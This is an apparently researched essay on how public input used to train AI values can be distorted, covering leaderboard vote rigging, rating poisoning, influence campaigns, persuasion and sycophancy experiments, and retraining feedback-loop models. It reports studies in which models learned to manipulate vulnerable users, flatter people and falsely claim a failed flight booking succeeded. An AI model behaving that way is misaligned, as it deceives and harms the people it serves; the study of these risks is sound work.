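Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise high rankings on the site. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes. With more than 190 models on the site, the model an attacker wants to promote appears in only about 1% of new comparisons. But ratings are relative, so votes on other pairs also affect its rank. In the simulations, voting strategically on every pair shown improved a model's rank with hundreds of new votes.

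Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) reached a similar estimate in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, where changing the ranking in an offline copy of the site took roughly a thousand votes. They worked with the site's developers on defences such as limits on how fast one visitor can vote. Neither study records an actual campaign or shows whether anyone has rigged the live ranking.

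Elo ratings are closely analogous to reward models because both turn pairwise choices into scores, so a vote against a close rival helps a favourite in either system. Unlike an Elo ranking, which orders finished models, a reward model shapes how the next model behaves.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about training. It found that a few hundred hostile user ratings could make small open models state falsehoods as fact, with almost no change in their scores on a general test. The researchers ran these experiments on their own copies of the models, and nobody has reported such an attack on a chatbot in public use.

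### Influence operations and AI swarms

Campaigns about AI have already taken place on social media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Their users wrote prompts in Chinese, hid their location and asked for short English comments to post under invented identities.

The first group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI thinks the group's members probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, partly because they asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. The reports described how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Its vocabulary suggested a connection with China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish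 which organisation the members worked for.

OpenAI observed the banned accounts, their prompts and the matching posts, but it inferred who was behind them. The company also has a stake in the matter, since a related network had spread false claims about ChatGPT. It reports that most posts drew little or no reaction and that it found no sign of a shift in public opinion. Both campaigns targeted AI policy, not a model's values, and neither tried to enter a public-input exercise, but they do show that someone will pay people to impersonate Americans when discussing AI.

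In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that much more capable campaigns are coming. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. The article mixes observation with forecast and describes no deployed swarm that meets the whole definition.

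Schroeder and colleagues report that during Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Fabricated videos and news sites have since appeared during elections in several countries. The paper also discusses the "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that repeat the same articles across hundreds of addresses and have few human readers. The network appears to be aimed mainly at programs that collect training text for language models. Of these cases, it comes closest to a recorded attempt to change what AI systems tell people, but it works through published text, not ratings or surveys.

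The rest of what Schroeder and colleagues describe is projection. They expect one operator to be able to run thousands of personas, test messages on a huge scale and make opposing communities falsely appear to agree. They say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. This false consensus would be a particular problem for developers who look for principles that both sides support.

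### How large a coordinated group must be

Some groups coordinate openly. Couriers for the US delivery company DoorDash, for example, urged one another to decline badly paid orders so that the company's software would raise its offers. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how large such a group must be to succeed.

Suppose a share α of the people who supply a model's training data act together. They agree on a signal, such as an unusual mark in their CVs, and on the answer they want the model to give whenever it sees that signal. Success, S, is the share of signalled cases in which the trained model gives that answer. If the model fits its training data as well as possible, then

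S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ

ξ is the share of everybody else's data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how far the desired answer trails the most popular one in those cases, from 0 for a tie to 1 if nobody else gives the desired answer. The model follows the majority in each kind of case, so the group loses only where other people's lead is larger than the group's contribution. Other people's data with the signal makes up at most (1 − α) × ξ of all the data, and their lead is at most a fraction Δ of that. Dividing this lead by the group's share α gives the largest fraction of signalled cases the group can lose.

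Rearranging the formula gives the group size that guarantees a target level of success S*:

α = Δξ / (Δξ + 1 − S*)

For a 90% success rate, the required shares are:

| How common the signal is in other people's data (ξ) | Nobody else gives the desired answer (Δ = 1) | The desired answer trails by 60% to 40% (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 90.9% | 66.7% |

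Groups of these sizes are large enough, but smaller ones sometimes work too. On a single yes-or-no question that everybody answers, the model gives the group's answer every time once the group overturns the majority, so a group just over Δ/(1 + Δ) of the total is enough. With a 60–40 split, that threshold is one-sixth. The 21 invented judges who swung the median also made up just over one-sixth of the total.

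A small group has little chance of changing a model's answer to a question everybody votes on, but may succeed on a subject that other people rarely rate. In experiments on freelancers' CVs, Hardt and colleagues found that very small groups could control how a language model sorted the CVs they had marked. Their theorem concerns models that sort examples into categories, so its exact numbers don't carry over to RLHF. It applies equally to open groups, such as a union, and secret ones, such as a network of fake accounts.

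### Safeguards and their costs

Inviting people by lot is the most direct defence against flooding, because a campaign can't add its members to a sample the organisers draw. If 3% of the population belongs to a campaign, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about 30 members, and fewer than one such sample in a thousand will contain more than 50.

The weakness of a lottery is that most people decline the invitation. If all the campaign's members accept and only 10% of other people do, members make up almost a quarter of the final sample. Organisers can reduce the gap by paying participants and contacting them repeatedly, which costs money and time. A lottery also excludes people who have special knowledge or a lot at stake, unless they are drawn. Online panels are cheaper, but people sign up for them, so an agent like Westwood's could join.

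Identity checks are effective against invented people, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online lack identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names could also silence dissidents and whistleblowers. As a compromise, the researchers propose letting people prove they are real without revealing who they are, and perhaps charging a symbolic fee.

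A fee would do little against a well-funded campaign. If each fake answer costs five cents plus a one-dollar fee, 1,000 of them cost $1,050, a tiny fraction of what Broadband for America spent. The fee could also put off many genuine participants. Identity checks also fail against campaigns that use real people, as Philip Morris's did.

Organisers can also look for responses that are suspiciously alike, as UK officials did. This does not burden participants unless the detector makes a mistake. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes but also 5% of the genuine responses. Excluding everything it flags would remove 450 fake responses and 475 genuine ones, so just over half of those excluded would be genuine. Members of a union or church who copied the same suggested wording would be the most likely to be wrongly excluded, which could bias the result.

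AI makes fake responses harder to detect because fakes can vary their wording and real people increasingly use the same tools to write. Officials who publish their exact detection method help the next campaign avoid it, but if they keep it secret, outsiders have to trust that they removed bots and not inconvenient opinions. Maani and Gilmore ran into this difficulty when they tried to check the UK figures.

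The last safeguard changes how answers count. Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches explanatory notes to posts, shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name. The program predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first term is the overall average, and iᵤ reflects how generously the user rates. The product fᵤ × fₙ measures agreement between the user's viewpoint and the note's slant, which the program infers from past ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness beyond its appeal to one side, and a note generally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

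For example, suppose 80% of raters belong to side A. Everyone on side A rates note X at 1, and everyone on side B rates it at 0. Both sides rate note Y at 0.7. A plain average ranks X above Y, by 0.8 to 0.7. If the program places the two sides at +1 and −1, it attributes 0.5 of side A's rating of X to viewpoint and scores X at 0.5, while Y keeps its 0.7. Extra accounts on side A would raise X's plain average but not its score from the program.

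A campaign can respond by infiltrating the other side. Suppose 20% of an opposing group of 500 people supports a principle the campaign favors. If 300 fake participants join the group and vote for the principle, support rises to 50%. But to pass as members, they first have to vote with the group on other questions, which takes time and strengthens opinions the campaign may oppose.

This protection also disadvantages honest participants. A rule that requires agreement gives each side a veto, so it favours uncontroversial statements and may leave a developer with no instruction on the most divisive questions. Most notes proposed on X never appear. Anthropic's similar filter dropped both statements on the common good and individual liberty.

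Developers can combine these safeguards. A lottery with identity checks limits who takes part, and a rule that rewards agreement limits what a bloc inside the sample can do. Even together, they don't protect against a campaign that changes what genuine participants believe before anyone asks them.

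## Experiments on how AI systems change people's opinions

A chatbot can change what genuine participants believe even when nobody is running a campaign to influence them. These participants report their new beliefs honestly, so strategyproof rules and identity checks don't protect against the change. The harm to the criterion an AI learns from their answers depends on how far contact with an AI system shifts those answers, and on how much of the shift remains when developers next ask them.

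Even a modest shift in opinion can change a result. The forty judges who needed 21 invented allies to win under the median would need to convert only 11 of the other sixty, because each convert adds a vote to their side and takes one from the other.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The other two groups saw text suggested by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media in one group and criticise it in the other.

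In a survey afterwards, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, both small effects. The opinions expressed in people's writing shifted more, by about 0.5 standard deviations, so people wrote things they did not fully come to believe.

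Some participants accepted suggestions just to finish quickly, but haste does not explain the whole effect, because participants who spent four to six minutes on the task still wrote text that leaned toward the assistant's view by 0.34 standard deviations. Few noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own views, only 30% of participants called its suggestions unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and they measured opinion once, in the same session. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), the team ran two experiments with 2,582 people on topics where people hold firmer views. These included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and they are closer to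 the judgments about fairness that developers might collect. Participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, as Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports. Telling people beforehand or afterwards that the assistant might be biased did not noticeably reduce the shift, so developers can't expect to repair a survey by adding a disclaimer.

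### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

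In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

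When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and instructing the models to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models the participant's background added less than half a point on average. These results suggest that chatbots are less persuasive in disagreements purely about values, where new facts are of little use.

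When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Some opinions collected in a later survey could therefore rest on false claims, although deliberately trying to make one model fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions about candidates, in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Bailey and Torres report that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). Roughly a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues measured remained more than a month later.

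AI could be more or less persuasive in everyday use than in these experiments. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and people may resist more when they expect persuasion. But both teams studied people who had signed up to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. Nobody in either study had months of daily contact with the same system.

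### Moral advice and judgments of fairness

Moral judgments are closer to what developers would collect, but the experiments on them are much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept the conversation away from morality.

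The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants rated the scenarios again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

| Conversation | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
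| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew stronger, but the evidence for leniency supports only the claim that it lasted. Ratings also drifted down after the neutral conversations. Subtracting that drift leaves a shift of 0.47 points, about 6% of the length of the scale, both immediately after the conversations and two weeks later.

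The apparent shift could also be partly a statistical artefact. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, even without persuasion, and this chatbot always argued against the extreme. The neutral conversations can't rule this out, because their ratings started near the middle. The average first rating was 6.06. If a person's two ratings of the same scenario correlated at only 0.6, this effect alone would lower the high ratings in the table by about 0.6 and raise the low ones by about 1.1, which is close to what happened. A correlation that low is unlikely straight after the conversation, because people remember their first answer, and Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule the explanation out. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have guarded against this problem better.

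The chatbot only slightly changed participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer, so developers who asked about punishment would have collected less distorted answers than those who asked about immorality. The overall difference from the neutral condition had disappeared two weeks later.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people in Japan dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine. They asked whether it would be appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Each participant then read an argument from ChatGPT against their answer. 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma.

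Every participant read a counterargument, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway. Some probably would have, since the annotators studied by Ghafouri and colleagues often contradicted themselves. The pattern of who changed is more informative. People who were less confident in their first answer reversed it more often, while trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no detectable difference. In the footbridge dilemma, older participants who scored lower on cognitive tests were also more likely to adopt the chatbot's position. If chatbots influence some groups more than others, surveys will overstate support for the chatbot's view most in those groups.

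A chatbot that always opposes the user narrows a majority, whereas one that gives everybody the same advice would push the whole population one way. For example, if 70 people in 100 support an action and the opposing chatbot leads a third of each side to reverse, the split becomes about 57 to 43.

Commercial chatbots more often err in the other direction, by agreeing too much, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models posts about personal conflicts where other readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

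In one experiment, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic, to about the same degree as commercial models, or not. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and they were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic version persuading people that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in all.

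This is the most relevant of the large experiments because who was in the right is a judgment about fairness. The effect on a survey average could still be small, because sycophancy shifts each person's judgment in their own favour, and these shifts might cancel if both parties to a dispute answered. A criterion fitted to the answers of only one side, such as landlords but not tenants, would keep the full bias.

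### Questions without arguments

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, found no sign that using a language model to ask people about their values changes their answers. Participants spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4 on one of three subjects, including when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and then judged a set of test cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without talking to a model. The proportion answering yes to each test case was similar in the two groups.

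The most likely reason this result differs from those of the other experiments is that GPT-4 was told to find out what people thought and had no side to argue for. It therefore doesn't conflict with the results of Jakesch or Hackenburg, whose models had a position from the start. Newer experiments have mostly tested persuasion, and the closest to a repeat is Teng's neutral chatbot, which left ratings almost unchanged. But that chatbot avoided moral subjects, so the experiment didn't test neutral questions about them.

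The null result is also imprecise. Li and colleagues compared the groups in a plot and recruited only 20 to 30 people for each combination of method and subject. With 25 people writing paragraphs and 75 answering questions, the margin of error for the difference on one test case is about 23 percentage points, so a ten-point difference like the one Jakesch and colleagues found would not stand out. A consistent lean across many cases would be easier to see, but the plot is still better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

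An interviewer that takes no position can still direct people's attention. GPT-4 asked, for example, whether it is ethical to steal from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, and participants said that the process raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This may help people form more careful opinions, but a model that regularly raised the same considerations could shift their answers.

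### Influence that training rewards

The persuasive chatbots above followed instructions, but training can also teach a model to influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues did this deliberately, using 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would move the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average.

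Ordinary ratings can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Cheng's participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and were more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. A reward model trained on such ratings would score replies higher when they make people surer of themselves, and developers would see only that users were satisfied.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what could happen next. They started with a language model that its developer had trained to be safe and repeated three steps:

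1. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models.
2. The simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
3. The researchers retrained the model to give more replies like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like the rest.

In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and they rewarded encouragement. After a few rounds, the model encouraged their harmful plans. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give the rest appropriate advice, which earned the most approval from both groups. It still targeted the 2% when their descriptions no longer called them gullible.

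Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change in the model trained with 2% vulnerable users. Attempts to prevent such changes had mixed results. In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that it had booked a flight when the booking system had failed. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of travelling.

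A third setting came closest to changing people's minds. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. A chatbot could have the same incentive to change people's opinions if those who adopted its view then gave it better ratings.

These results come from simulated users whose reactions the researchers chose, and Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking setting is unrealistic. The simulation shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users reward them. The results also apply less to paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply and can't tailor the reply to that person.

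A milder version of the problem reached ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter them and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

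The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no specific test for sycophancy that could have stopped it. The episode confirms that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The company also published no measurements of whether users' opinions changed.

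### A loop from people to AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a bias passed from people to an AI system and then to other people. First, 50 participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sad, but participants called 53% of them sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as sad.

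Another 50 people did the same task and saw the program's answer after giving their own. They called 50% of the groups sad before seeing any of the program's answers, and 61% by the last stage. They weren't simply copying the program, because they answered each time before seeing its verdict. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

The program exaggerated the bias because its training rewarded correct predictions. If a picture gives little clue to how people will answer, the best strategy is to guess the more common answer every time. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the program on random labels, 53% of them "sad", and it called every group sad. Ratings of chatbot replies are also noisy, so a system that always gives the answer with the highest predicted approval could turn a slight majority preference into the same answer every time.

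Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and they chose white men 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterward. The share barely changed in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

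These judgments are not about values. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, on moving dots, an accurate program made people more accurate, so a more accurate AI could correct bias that an earlier one had caused. But developers have no correct answers to compare an AI against on questions about fairness. Glickman and Sharot also did not test whether the bias lasted after the session.

Their experiment did not test a full feedback loop, because they did not retrain the program on the answers of the people it had influenced. None of the other experiments with people did this either. Williams and colleagues retrained their model many times, but their simulated users' dispositions stayed the same from round to round. Experiments of this kind therefore can't show whether a shift in opinion would grow, settle or fade if developers repeatedly retrained a system on the answers of people it had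 influenced.

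## Models and usage data on the loop between AI outputs and opinion

Mathematical models can simulate the loop over any number of retraining rounds. In some, the loop settles harmlessly, while in others everybody ends up with the same view. The difference comes mostly from what the models assume about how strongly people respond to an AI system and whether opinions from outside the loop keep entering it. Records of how people use ChatGPT also offer some evidence.

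### Stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) set out the framework that most later work uses. In this framework, the source of the data depends on the model in use, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source. For example, if a bank's program rates an applicant as risky and the bank therefore charges a high interest rate, that rate makes default more likely.

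D(θ) denotes the data that appear once a model with settings θ is in use. Each round of retraining finds the settings with the lowest average error on data from D(θ) and deploys them in place of θ. For an AI trained on public judgments, θ is the learned criterion, and D(θ) is the answers people give after living with a system that applies it.

A learned criterion is a *stable point* if retraining on the opinions it produced leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to changes in the criterion. When the criterion is one number and the developers minimise squared error, this means that people's answers move by less than the criterion did. The distance to the stable point then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

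If people respond more abruptly, retraining may never settle. In one counterexample, every answer is 0 when the criterion is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so retraining flips the criterion between 0 and 1 forever. A public that always backed the opposite side from the AI would behave like this.

A stable point is also not necessarily the most accurate model. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose 60% of people approve of an action when the system predicts an even split, and each ten points added to the prediction raise actual approval by two points. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because exactly 62.5% of people then approve. But a prediction of 66.7%, which raises approval to 63.3%, has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2333 against 0.2344). Although this prediction is too high, it increases the majority, and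 opinions are easier to predict when they are less evenly split. A developer trying to minimise error would therefore have an incentive to push people towards agreement.

Ordinary retraining doesn't look for that lowest error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once, but to find the most accurate model, they would have to compare every possible model, each on the data it would produce.

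Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a system has influenced opinion. *Performative Prediction* describes stable models that fit current answers as well as any model can, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape events while making predictions that are practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### A worked example of a biased loop

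The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a criterion is a single number between 0 and 1, and that the public's own view is 0.3. In each round, people's reported view moves 80% of the way from 0.3 towards the criterion in use. Training then adds a bias of 0.05. If the current criterion is θ, the next one is

0.3 + 0.8 × (θ − 0.3) + 0.05 = 0.11 + 0.8θ

Developers who survey people before anyone has used the system get a criterion of 0.35. The next rounds give 0.39, 0.42 and 0.45, and the criterion eventually settles at 0.55. Each round adds a bias of 0.05, and 80% of the accumulated error carries over into the next round's answers. The total error is therefore 0.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25, five times the bias.

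By then the public reports a view of 0.50, and the criterion is 0.05 higher, the same gap as in the first round. Developers who compared the criterion only with their latest survey would therefore miss the drift. To see it, they would have to compare the criterion with the first survey.

A small, steady bias is a realistic assumption. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how optimising a model against a learned reward can amplify a bias in annotators' preferences. An influence of 80% is a much stronger assumption, chosen to make the effect easy to see. Nobody has measured the actual influence over years of use. At 20%, the criterion would settle at 0.36, and the loop would have little effect.

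Answers from people whom the system has not influenced weaken the loop. If these answers make up half of each round's data, the next criterion is 0.23 + 0.4θ, and the criterion settles near 0.38. The table shows other cases.

| Share of answers from uninfluenced people | Criterion settles at (80% influence on the rest) | Criterion settles at (50% influence on the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.40 |
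| 10% | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first few per cent of fresh answers reduce the error most. Even a full supply leaves an error of 0.05, because fresh answers don't correct bias in the training itself.

In the same example, a coordinated campaign that raises the criterion by 0.1 in a single round and then stops would still leave it about 0.05 higher after three more rounds and 0.01 higher after ten. A campaign that raises it by 0.02 in every round acts like extra bias and eventually leaves it 0.1 higher.

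All of this depends on the public's own view staying at 0.3. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic framework has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first. If people instead adopt each round's reported view as their own, their view no longer returns to 0.3. The criterion then rises by 0.04 every round, passes 0.55 after five rounds and continues to the end of the scale. Even if only a third of each shift became permanent, the criterion would eventually rise by about 0.03 a round. Persuasion experiments found that about a third of a chatbot's effect remained after a month, but this doesn't show that the remaining effect would be permanent.

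### The case that retraining corrects itself

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. His model divides every answer into a part that reflects the deployed system and a part that does not, which he calls the stable signal. Without the training bias, the worked example fits this model, and the criterion returns to 0.3 from any starting point, even 0.9. In Hardt's own example, clicks on a website depend 90% on how prominently the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, but repeated retraining still ends up ranking the items by quality.

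He proves that this can work even if people respond more than one-for-one to the system, provided that developers penalise large predictions during training. The penalty changes the size of the final scores but keeps their order. That may be enough for ranking chatbot replies, but not for setting a parameter such as the power mean's p, whose value determines which policy is chosen.

Hardt also shows that developers can measure the feedback from three successive models. In the worked example, the criterion goes from 0.35 to 0.39 to 0.422. The second change is 80% of the first, so the strength of the influence is 0.8. But correcting for it gives 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.55, not 0.3. The method can't separate a constant training bias from the public's own view, because neither depends on the model. The calculation also fails if opinion shifts for other reasons between rounds.

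Feedback is only guaranteed to preserve the order of the scores if the system influences opinion equally on every subject. Suppose the stable signal contributes 0.20 to one reply's score and 0.15 to another's, and each round feedback adds back 50% of the first reply's current score and 80% of the second's. The scores settle at 0.40 and 0.75, so the reply with the weaker signal ends up with the higher score. Unequal influence is likely, since chatbots seem to persuade people more easily with information than with moral appeals, and people who are unsure change their minds more often.

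A criterion can drift even when nobody's opinion changes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a chatbot and a reward model that developers retrain in turn while human preferences stay fixed. Training steers the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrates. Those replies then dominate the data for the next reward model and can reinforce the error. The researchers reduced the problem in a small language model by adding a penalty that accounts for how each reply would later change the reward model. Developers who see their criterion moving would need to rule out this explanation before concluding that public opinion has changed.

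### How double-counting leads to lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the risk that people and an AI system become certain too early because each treats the other's view as new evidence. The paper defines *lock-in* as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

In their model, one AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everybody makes a noisy measurement in each round. Each user also sees the AI's current estimate, and the AI sees every user's. They combine these estimates, weighting each by its *precision*, a measure of confidence that grows with evidence.

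The *trust matrix* is a table of how much of one participant's precision another accepts. An entry of 0 means ignoring the other participant, 1 means taking their stated confidence at face value, and 0.2 means counting only a fifth of it. The AI trusts each user to degree λ₁, each user trusts the AI to degree λ₂, and users don't talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to reach the true value if

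(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and reaches it otherwise.

The reason is double-counting. A user's opinion goes into the AI's estimate, and the user then reads that estimate as independent confirmation. The AI's developers make the same mistake when they treat the user's new confidence as fresh evidence. One unit of the AI's confidence adds λ₂ units to each user's confidence. The AI then gets back λ₁λ₂ units from each of the N − 1 users, or (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units in total. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the original unit returns as about four. After five round trips it has grown to roughly 1,000, with no new evidence added. Real measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon make up almost none of the total. With trust of 0.05 in both directions, about three-quarters of the recycled confidence disappears on each round trip, and the measurements come to dominate.

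Numerical simulations matched the theorem. When the product was 0.9, the runs approached the true value. At exactly 1.0, they also approached it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, all 15 runs converged to a wrong value.

How easily the threshold is crossed depends largely on how the AI's confidence grows with the number of users. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. But if the AI treats the average of all its users as worth one person's opinion, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

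A wrong value may also be close to the right one, because the theorem puts no minimum on the error. If 100 users make independent errors, the average of their first measurements is typically off by about a tenth of one user's error, and the group might lock in near that average. Errors that everyone shares, such as a slant in the AI's original training, would not cancel. Questions of fairness have no measurable true value, so the nearest equivalent of a false belief is a view that people would not have reached by pooling their own opinions.

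### The simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play members of the public. Each started with an opinion taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The opinions covered four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that could see the group's opinions, and the members of the public consulted it and then restated their views. A larger model placed every statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

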